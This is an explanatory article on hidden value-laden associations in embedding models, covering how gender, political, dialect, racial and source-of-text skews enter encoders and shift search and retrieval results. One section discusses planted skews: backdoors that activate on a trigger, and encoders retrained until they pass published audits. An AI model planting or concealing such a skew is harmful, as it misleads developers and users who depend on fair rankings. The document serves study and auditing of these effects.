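# Can hidden value-laden structure in embedding models shape downstream applications undetected?

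## What embedding models are and what "hidden" and "value-laden" mean

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model assigns to a piece of text, an image, a user or a product. The model is called an encoder, or embedding model. Encoders give similar inputs similar vectors, so a computer can estimate how alike two things are by comparing numbers instead of matching words. A search for "heart attack" can therefore find a page that mentions only "myocardial infarction". Search engines, recommender systems and AI assistants use embeddings this way to decide what people see.

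An embedding is a long list of numbers. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, the programmer Willison ran a small encoder from the Chinese company Alibaba on the single word "hi" and got 1,024 numbers. The older all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces 384 for each sentence or paragraph, according to Interfaze's *All MiniLM L6 V2*. The numbers have no labels, and nobody decided in advance that the 17th would track medicine or the 203rd politeness. Training determines what they encode, and a recognisable attribute usually corresponds to a direction across many coordinates rather than to a single one. Structure in an embedding space is therefore hidden in the basic sense that a developer can read every number and learn nothing from them.

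### From numbers to a ranking

The usual score of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of two vectors' corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

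A dense retriever is a search component built on this score. It embeds every document once and stores the vectors in an index. When a query arrives, it embeds the query and returns the documents with the highest similarity, often only the top ten or so. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then writes an answer from those documents, and the user may never see the ranking.

Suppose an encoder produces only three numbers for each text. The first measures how much the text concerns leadership, the second how much practical advice it contains, and the third its gendered wording, with positive values for male and negative for female. Someone searches for "how to become a better leader". The query has no gendered words, but most leaders in the training text were men, and the encoder assigns the query (0.9, 0.4, 0.2). Articles A and B are identical except that A follows a male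 manager and B a female one. Article C is a more general advice piece, with less on leadership and no gendered words.

| Article | Embedding | Similarity to the query | Similarity if the query's gender number were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (male manager) | (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.985 | 0.944 |
| B (female manager) | (0.8, 0.5, −0.3) | 0.864 | 0.944 |
| C (general advice) | (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 0.915 | 0.933 |

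The products add up to 0.72 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.98 for A and 0.72 + 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.86 for B. B drops from a tie for first place to last, behind a less relevant article. If the application shows only two results, it leaves B out. The gap comes from multiplying the query's gender number by the document's, so there is no gap if either is zero. In an index of millions of documents, where neighbouring scores may differ only in the third decimal place, a much smaller gap could have the same effect.

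### Training by contrast

Most modern encoders start as a pretrained language model, which developers then train on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. This training moves the embeddings of matching texts closer together and those of other texts further apart. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls this contrastive method the dominant recipe for sentence and retrieval encoders. A copy of the Hugging Face model card for *all MiniLM L6 v2* lists about 1.17 billion training pairs, from sources that include WikiHow, Simple Wikipedia and duplicate questions on Stack Exchange.

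Training works through the pairs in batches and tries to make a quantity called the loss small. For query $q_i$, whose matching document is $d_i$, in a batch of $N$ pairs, the standard contrastive loss is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s(q_i,d_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s(q_i,d_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity score and $\tau$, the temperature, is a small positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Each similarity is divided by $\tau$ and exponentiated. The result for the query's own document is then divided by the sum of the results for every document in the batch, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this fraction. The fraction behaves like the probability of picking the right document out of the batch. With a temperature of 0.1 and similarities of 0.8 for the match and 0.6 and 0.2 for two other documents, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss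 is 0.13. If the match scores 0.6 and one of the others 0.8, the fraction falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13. Training then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the loss.

Developers vary the details. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) describes a multilingual encoder trained first on loosely matched pairs in batches of 8,192, then on better data with "hard negatives", documents that resemble a match but aren't one. Its loss, adapted from Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding, excludes any document whose similarity to the query exceeds the labelled match's by more than a set margin, since it may well be a match that nobody labelled.

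People choose the pairs, the negatives and the margin, but the formula doesn't restrict which attributes of a text an encoder can use to tell a match from a non-match. If gendered wording helps in the training data, an encoder that uses it will have a lower loss.

### One publisher, many developers

Few developers train an encoder from scratch. Most build on one that somebody else has published. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, ranks encoders by a week's traffic on its own platform. Its *Text Embedding Models* page lists Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding 8B, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and bge-m3 from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence at the top. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, the analyst firm theCUBE Research counted about 1.55 billion downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in seven months of 2026, years after its release.

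Downloads are a rough guide to use because they count how often a model's files are fetched, not how many queries it handles, as Friedman notes in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most popular of its more than two million public models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. In Friedman's sample of heavily downloaded models, encoders and ranking models together had more downloads than the text-generating models that get most of the public attention.

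The same encoder can serve very different applications. A recommender compares a user's vector with the vectors of films or products. A moderation tool flags posts using a small classifier trained on post embeddings. A hiring tool can score applicants by how close each CV's vector is to that of the job advertisement. Developers can also retrain an encoder to make a new one. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026) presents a Persian retriever adapted from Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B with just over a million query-document pairs. An association in the original encoder may or may not survive this kind of retraining.

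Changing encoders is also a nuisance. The coordinates of two encoders do not normally correspond, so a developer who switches has to embed the whole document collection again. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) describes how Nvidia designed around this problem by extending an earlier text encoder to document images while preserving its text embeddings. Developers can therefore keep their existing indexes, along with whatever associations those text embeddings contain.

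Developers often have little information when choosing an embedding model. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) notes that industry labs supply the leading encoders for text and images through a paid interface or as downloadable weights, without the full data, recipes and code for the later training stages. OpenEmbed and Yalda-Embedding are exceptions. The Open Source Initiative argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that without data and code, "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream."

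### When structure is value-laden

Some structure in an embedding space is uncontroversial, such as the separation of medicine from football. Structure is value-laden when associations or directions in the space favour a social group, a political side or a moral outlook once an application uses the space to rank or score. Because this definition depends on use, it is hard to apply by looking at the geometry alone.

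*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff) illustrates the difficulty with two searches. A search for "ovarian cancer" should favour documents about women, but a search for "salary negotiation tips" should not favour either sex. In the salary search, swapping male for female wording in an otherwise identical document should not change its ranking. According to the evidence the paper reviews, dense retrievers often score the male version higher. Because the same calculation ranks documents in both searches, removing gender from the embedding space would repair the salary search but damage the cancer search.

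Chen and colleagues draw the line at whether gender matters to what the searcher needs. That works for the easy cases, but they deliberately do not define desirable behaviour, and they leave acceptable thresholds to a wider discussion that includes regulators. They are right to do so, because measuring vectors can show how large a gap is, but whether the gap is justified depends on what the search is for.

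Politics is a harder case. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, wrote pairs of queries about the same news story, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. For a proposal to raise the US minimum wage, one query asked about poverty and the other about lost jobs. If the encoder then finds articles with a matching slant, one could say that it is working as intended, since the user chose the words and the system found similar ones. Tang and colleagues grant that similarity search makes some of this expected, but they object that this defence assumes people need documents that agree with them. They accept some tailoring, since a patient's background can be a good reason to return different health documents, as with sickle cell disease, which is more common in some groups than in others. A retriever that matches the user's slant favours a side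 when it ranks, so it is value-laden under the definition above, whether or not it does harm.

Researchers test whether an attribute is present in embeddings by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the vectors. Tang and colleagues fitted probes to query embeddings from four encoders. The probes separated left-leaning from right-leaning queries with an F1 score of about 85%, and African American Language from White Mainstream English with about 99%. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, and 100% is perfect.) Tang and colleagues also compared these probes with a baseline that used only the encoder's input layer, where each word has the same vector in every context. Most later layers contained additional information, so the signal generally involved more than vocabulary, although one encoder, BGE, was an exception on the political queries.

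A successful probe does not show that an application is skewed. In the three-number example, a probe could read gender perfectly from articles A and B even if the query's gender number were zero and the two articles tied. Tang and colleagues likewise treat the success of their own probes as a precondition for this kind of skew, not as proof of it.

### Three senses of "undetected"

An association is *unexamined* when nobody has tested for it. Tang and colleagues observe that researchers typically evaluate dense retrievers with neutral queries. A skew that appears only when the wording signals politics or dialect will therefore go unnoticed until somebody tests with such queries, which often takes few resources.

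An association can be *missed* when developers test the encoder with tests that cannot detect it. The standard test is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public set of tasks for comparing encoders. Its retrieval tasks reward an encoder for placing relevant documents near the top. If articles A and B count as equally relevant, swapping them leaves the score unchanged, so an encoder that always puts the male version first loses no points. Tang and colleagues chose their open-weight encoders for high MTEB performance, and every one still skewed its results toward the asker's political side. A developer who relied on the leaderboard would have had no warning of this and would have needed a different test to detect it.

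Finally, an association can be *undetectable*, meaning that no feasible test would reveal it, even to someone who suspected it was there. This is a much stronger claim, and it needs a mathematical argument of the kind used in cryptography. Even many examples of skews that nobody had looked for would not support it.

### Accidental and planted structure

Accidental structure arises from the training data and method without anyone intending it. Planted structure is added by someone who controls the data or the weights and wants to change what applications do. It may be a backdoor, which stays inactive until the input contains a chosen trigger, or a bias that affects ordinary inputs. A publisher that notices an accidental association and releases the encoder anyway may be negligent, but the association is still accidental.

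Whether a skew is accidental or planted matters most for testing. A test that detects an accidental association in one encoder has a fair chance of working on the next, because no one is adjusting the association to get it past an audit. Someone who plants a skew, however, can read the published tests and keep training until the encoder passes them. Finding gender associations in many encoders is not evidence that anyone has tampered with one, and a laboratory demonstration that tampering is possible does not show that it has happened outside the laboratory. Both Chen and colleagues and Tang and colleagues warn that their methods for locating a bias could also help someone who wanted to amplify it.

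For hidden value-laden structure to shape applications undetected, several things would have to be true:

1. Ordinary training puts social, political or moral associations into the geometry.
2. Those associations change what applications do, in search results and generated answers and in recommendation, hiring and the scoring of AI outputs.
3. Measurements of the embedding space do not reliably reveal which associations will have such effects.
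4. Developers cannot simply remove an unwanted association and keep everything else.
5. Somebody with access to the training process can plant a distortion on purpose.
6. A developer who reuses the encoder cannot find the distortion, whether it waits for a trigger or acts on every input.

Each of these premises can be true or false independently. Accidental associations could alter millions of search results even if nobody has ever planted a skew deliberately. Even after someone has measured and removed an encoder's accidental associations, a planted skew could still escape every test.

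## How associations enter the geometry

### Words that occur together

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) reports that companies were already using word vectors widely when researchers found stereotypes in them. Word vectors are an older kind of embedding, with one fixed vector for each word. The step from "man" to "king" in these embeddings resembles the step from "woman" to "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) showed that the same arithmetic produces the pairing in their title, *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* They also computed a single gender direction from words that are gendered by definition. Any other word's position along this direction measures how strongly the embedding associates that word with men or women.

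Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases*, compared word vectors with results from the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure people's automatic associations. The vectors, derived from large public collections of text, reproduced the human pattern. Female words lay closer to family and the arts than to careers and mathematics, and male words showed the reverse. The paper's measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares average similarities between sets of words.

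Nobody put these associations in by hand. GloVe, a standard method for making word vectors, counts how often words appear near each other and then looks for vectors that satisfy

$$w_i\cdot u_j+b_i+c_j\approx\log X_{ij}$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is a weighted count of how often word $j$ appears near word $i$, $w_i$ is the vector of word $i$, and $u_j$ is a second vector for word $j$, used when it is the neighbour. The per-word numbers $b_i$ and $c_j$ largely account for how common each word is. If "astronomer" appears near "he" more often than expected from the overall frequencies of the two words, the vector of "astronomer" has to point further towards the neighbour vector of "he".

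Brunet and colleagues traced one such association, of men with science and women with the arts, back to the articles behind it. They ranked 20 years of *New York Times* articles by their estimated effect on the association's WEAT score. The estimates came from influence functions, which use the finished vectors to approximate how those vectors would change if one article's word counts were subtracted. Deleting each article in turn and retraining would have taken far too long, and random variation between training runs would have hidden the effect of a single article. To check the estimates, they deleted groups of articles and retrained.

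The estimates closely tracked the real changes ($r^2$ of at least 0.985). Deleting 1,000 well-chosen articles, 0.07% of the archive, reversed the association. Deleting 10,000 such articles, still under 1%, also cut the score in word2vec, a different kind of word vector, from 1.35 to 0.11 without significantly reducing performance on a standard analogy test. Random deletions had almost no effect. The experiments also covered a Wikipedia corpus and a second association. Across all of them, 38 of 40 targeted deletions changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random ones.

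Most of the influential articles were unsurprising. Obituaries of male scientists strengthened the association, as did a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. An article on the glass ceiling in astronomy weakened it. But some of the most influential articles contained only synonyms of the test's science and arts words, so a developer searching the archive for the tested words would have missed them.

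The 0.07% figure partly reflects a weakness of the measure. WEAT averages over a few words, and removing a handful of articles greatly changes the vectors of rare ones such as "astronomy" and "hers". The newspaper's gender associations in general do not depend on 1,000 articles.

### What labelled pairs add

The best evidence on what contrastive training adds to an encoder comes from source bias, an association that is neither moral nor political. Dai and colleagues (2024) used the term in *Neural Retrievers Are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, where they reported that dense retrievers rank passages written by a large language model above human passages with the same meaning. Source bias is useful here because researchers can test whether the training pairs cause it by changing only the pairs and seeing whether the preference changes.

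Early explanations treated the preference as inherent in the retrievers. Dai and colleagues pointed to the similar architectures of retrievers and language models. Wang and colleagues proposed in *Perplexity Trap* (2025) that retrievers inherit from pretraining a preference for text with low perplexity, which is text that a language model can easily predict. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity. If either explanation is right, dense retrievers should favour machine-written text regardless of which pairs their developers later train them on.

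In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) set out to reproduce source bias in four retrievers and noticed that all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large public set of search queries with passages that annotators marked as relevant. They therefore tested encoders before and after that training. Each question had a correct passage in two versions, a human original and a rewrite by the language model Llama 2, and the encoder searched a collection containing both. The table shows how often each version ranked first for one encoder, Contriever, on 7,830 questions from the NQ320K dataset. For the remaining questions, some other passage ranked first.

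| Contriever's training on labelled pairs | Human version came first | Machine version came first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| NQ320K with human-written passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| NQ320K with machine rewrites | 22.1% | 36.7% |

In the last two rows, the starting encoder and the meaning of the training passages were the same, but replacing the human passages with machine rewrites reversed the preference.

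Without any labelled pairs, the encoder E5 strongly favoured machine text on a set of scientific claims and human text on NQ320K. Training on MS MARCO usually left encoders favouring machine text, but one slightly favoured human text on NQ320K. Xion and Nejdl's claim that MS MARCO "consistently" shifts rankings towards machine text is a little too strong. Their results rule out a uniform preference across all dense retrievers, but E5's results show that an encoder can favour one kind of text before it is trained on labelled pairs.

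Xion and Nejdl also tested whether perplexity explains the preference. For each pair of passages, they checked whether the version that was more predictable to the retriever's own encoder also got the higher score. If perplexity drove the preference, this should happen in well over half the pairs. The rate was near or below 50%, and for Contriever on the scientific claims it was 42.2%.

### Why the labels have this effect

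Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared 13 encoders on 14 datasets and then examined the geometry. They scored the balance of human and machine text in the top five results, giving higher places more weight, on a scale from −1 (all machine) to +1 (all human). For example, the score is −0.11 if machine text takes the first two places and human text the other three. The five encoders that had large-scale training on relevance labels averaged between about −0.10 and −0.12 and scored below zero on every dataset. The other eight, which include general-purpose encoders such as BGE and E5, showed no shared tendency toward either kind of text.

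Huang and colleagues then took three encoders that had been trained without relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO. The number of encoder and dataset combinations that favoured machine text rose from 16 of 42 to 38 of 42.

Their explanation is that the passages annotators accept differ in style from the rest. Accepted passages in MS MARCO have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. To look for this overlap in the embedding space, Huang and colleagues computed two average steps:

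$$\delta_{\text{label}}=\text{mean}\left[h(d^{+})-h(d^{-})\right]\qquad \delta_{\text{source}}=\text{mean}\left[h(d^{\text{machine}})-h(d^{\text{human}})\right]$$

Here $h(d)$ is the embedding of passage $d$, $d^{+}$ is an accepted passage, and $d^{-}$ is a rejected one, which a keyword search found for the same query but which is not the query's labelled match. The first step goes from rejected to accepted passages, and the second from human to machine text. In a space of 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is nearly always between −0.11 and 0.11. The cosine between these two steps was above 0.11 on most datasets, but near or below it on a few. Rewriting a passage by machine thus tends to move its embedding partly in the direction from rejected to accepted passages.

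The contrastive loss explains how this can happen. Huang and colleagues show that if the scoring function could take any form, the score that minimises the loss would be the logarithm of a ratio, namely how likely a document is to appear as a match for the query divided by how likely it is to appear as a non-match. Splitting the document into its content $m$ and its style $a$ gives

$$s^{*}(q,d)=\log\frac{p_{+}(m\mid q)}{p_{-}(m\mid q)}+\log\frac{p_{+}(a\mid q,m)}{p_{-}(a\mid q,m)}+C(q)$$

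where $p_{+}$ and $p_{-}$ are probabilities among matches and non-matches. $C(q)$ is the same for every document and does not affect the ranking. The content term is what a developer wants. The style term disappears only if each style is equally common among matches and non-matches with the same content.

Suppose that, for some content, 60% of the matches but only 40% of the non-matches are polished. A polished passage then gains log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and an unpolished one loses the same amount. At a temperature of 0.1, the two differ by 0.08 in similarity, which is more than the gap between first and second place in the earlier search for leadership advice. Male wording or a political slant would raise similarity in the same way if it were more common among matches than non-matches, although these experiments did not test that.

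Huang and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing only the non-matches. One version used passages that annotators had accepted for other queries, so matches and non-matches came from the same pool and should have had a similar style. The average score was −0.023. Adding a "hard negative" for each query changed it to −0.097, and using only hard negatives gave −0.109. The first version's score was the closest to zero of the three, but that version was slightly worse at finding relevant passages.

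The two teams disagree less about perplexity than it might seem from their papers. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, Huang and colleagues found only a tiny correlation between a passage's perplexity and its score (−0.02 to −0.03). Perplexity seems to be one sign of a broader difference between accepted and rejected passages. Huang and colleagues describe relevance labels as a plausible contributor to source bias rather than its only cause. This caution is sensible because changing the non-matches also changes how difficult the training is.

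### Preferences that annotators never stated

Annotators see only a small part of a document collection, and how a dataset is built affects which part. For MIRACL, a retrieval dataset based on Wikipedia, people wrote questions from the first 100 words of articles. Introductory paragraphs were therefore more likely to be labeled relevant than paragraphs from the middle, although nobody had decided that introductions are better.

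Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, tested whether encoders pick up such patterns, starting with an artificial case. They took 1,000 matching query-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and about 200,000 similar unlabeled answers. They added a meaningless marker to the start of 90% of the relevant answers and 10% of the others, then trained two small encoders on this data. In the test set, half the relevant answers and half the others had the marker, so it no longer carried any information. The encoders still ranked relevant answers lower when they lacked the marker. Encoders trained with the marker on half of each group showed no such effect, and neither did BM25, a keyword-matching formula that uses no labels.

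Valentini and colleagues then studied three strong encoders: BGE, Nvidia's NV-Embed-v2 and Alibaba's gte-Qwen2-7B. A simple classifier, trained on BGE's document embeddings with no access to queries, learned to tell accepted training documents from rejected ones. It also did better than chance on most new datasets. When classifiers built on the three encoders scored the same documents, their scores had correlations between 0.49 and 0.69. The researchers attribute this to shared annotation habits, since the encoders' training data overlap heavily.

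Documents with high scores tended to be broad, self-contained explanations. On Stack Exchange, high-scoring answers explained theory and low-scoring ones gave step-by-step instructions. On most datasets, relevant documents with low scores were harder to find. To rule out other causes, such as length, Valentini and colleagues matched high-scoring and low-scoring Wikipedia paragraphs on several features and had a language model write queries for each. All three encoders found the high-scoring paragraphs substantially more easily, while the gap for BM25 was much smaller.

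Only the experiment with the marker shows cause and effect. For the three real encoders, Valentini and colleagues acknowledge that they found only an association, though it remained after they controlled for several alternative explanations. They found evidence of worse results for some documents, but not of worse retrieval overall.

Source bias and the preference for explanations over instructions both show that training pairs can put a preference into an embedding space without anyone choosing it. Neither preference is moral or political, and these experiments don't show how strongly the pairs used to train today's encoders favour a social group or a political side.

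### Following gender through an encoder

Chen and colleagues searched trained encoders for the parts that make gendered wording change a score. They used 118 gender-neutral queries, each with one relevant and one irrelevant document in male, female and neutral versions. For the query "career opportunities nurse", for example, the relevant document explains why nursing is a great career for men, for women or for "you". Many documents scored about the same in all three versions. Where they differed, gendered versions tended to score lower than neutral ones, and male versions higher than female ones.

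All five encoders in the study are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector called its input embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with attention heads that move information between tokens. Finally, the encoder uses either the average of the token vectors or the vector of a special summary token as the embedding of the whole text.

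The first method, activation patching, takes three runs:

1. Run the encoder on the lower-scoring version of a document and save the intermediate vectors.
2. Do the same with the higher-scoring version.
3. Run the lower-scoring version again, but replace one intermediate vector with the corresponding one from the other version, and see how far the score moves.

Replacing the vectors of the gendered words changed the score even when it was done before the first layer, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the gender signal is already present in the input embeddings. The design partly guarantees this finding, because the two versions differ only in their gendered words and any difference in score has to start there. The signal's path through the later layers is more informative. In encoders that use a summary token, the gendered words mattered less in later layers and the summary token mattered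 more, which suggests that attention heads carry the signal to the summary token. In encoders that average the token vectors, the signal stayed with the gendered words.

Chen and colleagues used path patching to find the heads responsible. They replaced the output of one head, recorded what reached a chosen later point, then reran the encoder with only that point changed. This isolates a single route through the network. In most of the encoders, a few heads in the last two layers accounted for most of the effect, and the same heads mattered for all three comparisons between versions. In the fifth, a MiniLM model, the effect was weaker and more spread out.

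Chen and colleagues then replaced the output of these heads with its average over the whole dataset, which removes the information the heads carry about any particular document. The differences in score shrank, especially between male and female versions, but the largest differences between gendered and neutral versions remained. In those cases the neutral word was also in the query, as with "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?", and this overlap gave the neutral document an advantage. Chen and colleagues therefore examined what else the heads were doing and found that they gave more attention to words shared with the query in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones.

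The same heads therefore carry both gender and term matching, the signal that a document contains the words someone is searching for. The heads probably pick out words that tend to matter in searches, including gendered words, since a dense retriever embeds documents before any query arrives and can't look up the query's words.

This makes gender harder to remove. Switching off the heads could also damage the word matching that makes the encoder useful. Chen and colleagues used a gentler method, adding a multiple of the average difference between male and female versions to the heads' output. The sign of the multiple determined whether scores moved towards the female or the male versions. Applying the same method to the input embeddings shrank the difference with either sign, so it may only have added noise.

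However, two signals that share a head can still be separable. If gender and term matching lie along perpendicular directions in a head's output, a developer could in principle remove one and keep the other. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the directions are perpendicular. The five encoders are also small and fairly old, so the result may not hold for encoders built from large language models.

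### Moral concepts in language models

In encoders built from large language models, such as NV-Embed-v2 and the Qwen family, any moral structure in the language model is present before contrastive training begins.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for such structure in three OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. The study uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgement to a few basic concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. Each probe multiplies every number in the vector by a weight and adds the results, so its weights define a direction in the model's internal space.

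The six moral directions are distinct but have something in common. Their cosines averaged about 0.26. They would be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if it represented the six concerns as unrelated. Six non-moral concepts, among them tense, topic and sentiment, gave 0.013 with the same method. This partial overlap among the moral directions appeared within the first 5,000 steps of pretraining in the smallest model, so learning to predict ordinary text was enough to produce it.

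The common part may not be specifically moral. Moral sentences are often emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would separate moral content from emotion. The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. When Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated them from an independent set of short moral stories, the old and new directions for the same concern had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21.

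Moral Foundations Theory also separates the concerns of care, fairness and liberty from those of loyalty, authority and sanctity. In surveys, this division predicts people's political orientation. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of it in the models, but with only six concerns, the test could not have reached statistical significance whatever the data.

None of the three models is an encoder. Contrastive training might preserve, weaken or rearrange these directions, and the experiments on source bias show how much changing the training pairs can affect an encoder. Finding a direction that separates sentences about loyalty from neutral ones also doesn't show that an encoder ranks loyalty above fairness. To test that, someone would have to write pairs of documents that make the same case, one appealing to loyalty and the other to fairness, and see which one the encoder ranks higher.

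## Effects on search results and generated answers

An association in an embedding space affects users when it changes which documents a search returns or what an assistant writes after reading them. The cleanest test is to keep the document collection fixed, change only the wording, and check whether the results change. Tang and colleagues did this with political slant and dialect, and measured how large the effects are in current encoders.

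### Political wording in the query

Tang and colleagues' collection held about 17,000 news articles from AllSides, a website that groups coverage of the same story and labels each article as left, centre or right. They kept only stories with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles, so the collection itself had no overall lean. A language model then wrote 3,723 pairs of queries. Both queries in a pair were about the same story and took the same angle, such as fairness or economic costs, so that differences in the retriever's results would not simply reflect a change of subject.

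For each query, they counted the left and right articles in the top ten:

$$\text{lean}(q)=\frac{n_{\text{right}}-n_{\text{left}}}{10}$$

The pull towards the asker's own side is the retriever's lean on the right-leaning query minus its lean on the left-leaning one, averaged over the query pairs. It is zero if the query's slant has no effect on retrieval. The table covers five dense retrievers and the keyword formula BM25.

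| Retriever | Pull on written pairs | Same, after the vocabulary control | Pull on Reddit questions (relevant articles only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.186 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.103 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.195 |

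Every retriever showed a small but statistically significant pull on the written pairs. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so a pull of 0.023 amounts to one such replacement in about every nine pairs of queries, and 0.045 to one in every four or five. No individual reader would notice this, but a service that answers millions of political queries would still send the two sides slightly different news.

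The more dramatic figures in the last column come from real questions that 1,327 liberal and 1,225 conservative users posted on two Reddit forums. Two language models judged each writer's politics from the rest of the post and had to agree. For this column, Tang and colleagues counted only articles that two other language models had judged relevant. Most result lists contained no such article, and those that did typically contained two, so a single article can change the score a lot. When all ten results were counted, the pull was 0.020 to 0.056 for the dense retrievers, similar to the figures for the written pairs. Liberals and conservatives on Reddit also ask about different things, whereas the written pairs control for topic.

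BM25 has no embedding space, yet its pull is among the largest in the table for both sets of queries. Someone who types "illegal aliens" will tend to get articles that use the phrase, whatever the search technology. So a good part of this effect may have nothing to do with hidden geometry, and replacing the encoder with keyword search would not get rid of it.

Tang and colleagues tried to separate the two. They scored each word by how much more often it appeared in right-leaning than in left-leaning queries, added up the scores of the words in each query to get its total $\text{lex}$, and fitted

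$$\text{pull}=\alpha+\beta\,(\text{lex}_{\text{right}}-\text{lex}_{\text{left}})+\text{error}$$

The constant $\alpha$, in the middle column of the table, estimates the pull for a pair whose two queries use equally partisan words. For most retrievers it is close to the original figure, so Tang and colleagues conclude that the encoders respond to more than surface vocabulary.

BM25 can only match words, yet its pull also remained after the control. The word scores must therefore miss some of the ways vocabulary affects a ranking, and any pull that remains in a dense retriever could have the same cause. The same study's probes cannot settle this, because they show what the embeddings contain and not what the rankings depend on. On the Reddit questions, the control left no significant pull for BGE and Qwen3, while the other three dense retrievers kept about 50% to 70% of theirs.

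### Health questions in African American Language

Unlike the political pull, giving a patient a worse answer because of dialect cannot be defended as relevance. Tang and colleagues tested for this using 112,165 replies from doctors on an online advice service. Each query was a patient's question, and the correct result was the reply that patient had received. The score is the reciprocal of that reply's rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth.

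The researchers ran three comparisons. First, they used software to rewrite 4,999 questions from White Mainstream English into African American Language, three times each. Second, they compared real questions in the two varieties, 659 in one and 647 in the other. Third, they had a language model translate the real African American Language questions into White Mainstream English and searched again.

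| Retriever | Loss from rewriting into African American Language | Gap between real questions | Gain from translating real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |

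A loss of 0.05 would result if the right reply fell from first to second place for one question in ten. All the losses in the first column are significant, as are all the gaps in the second except BGE's.

Neither column isolates dialect perfectly. The software made mistakes that no speaker of the dialect would make, such as "for me gum" for "my gum" and "Shems" for "I'm", and these may cause errors in any encoder. The real questions came from different patients with different complaints. The distinctive words in the African American Language group included "periods" and "baby", which relate to the medical problem.

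The translations are more informative because they start from the same patient's question. They helped BGE, Nemotron and BM25, which suggests that these three penalise the dialect, but made no measurable difference for Qwen3, Octen and OpenAI. If dialect were the main reason for the gaps of 0.06 to 0.08 between real questions, translation should have narrowed them. From this test, Tang and colleagues put the natural dialect penalty for Qwen3, Octen and OpenAI at no more than 0.015 in either direction. Their statement elsewhere that dialect by itself causes the disparity therefore seems too strong for these three of the five encoders. It could still be right if the translations also lost medical details, which Tang and colleagues do not rule out.

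### Race in police records

Unlike Tang and colleagues, who varied the query, Dutta (2026) varied the documents in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models*. A language model wrote 50 short incident reports in the style of US police records, a setting where a missed search result could affect an investigation. The reports covered violent crime, property crime and neutral matters such as witness statements. Each had one version with no racial descriptor and four that described the person as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic. Six encoders then scored the reports against 20 queries such as "Who assaulted someone?", for a total of 10,800 comparisons.

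Adding "White" made no significant difference to the average similarity. Adding "Asian" or "Hispanic" lowered it in all three kinds of report, and adding "Black" lowered it in the two kinds about crime. Dutta suggests that the encoders treat White as the default, so any other racial descriptor moves a report away from a query that mentions no race. The largest difference was 0.068 standard deviations, and by convention anything under 0.2 is negligible.

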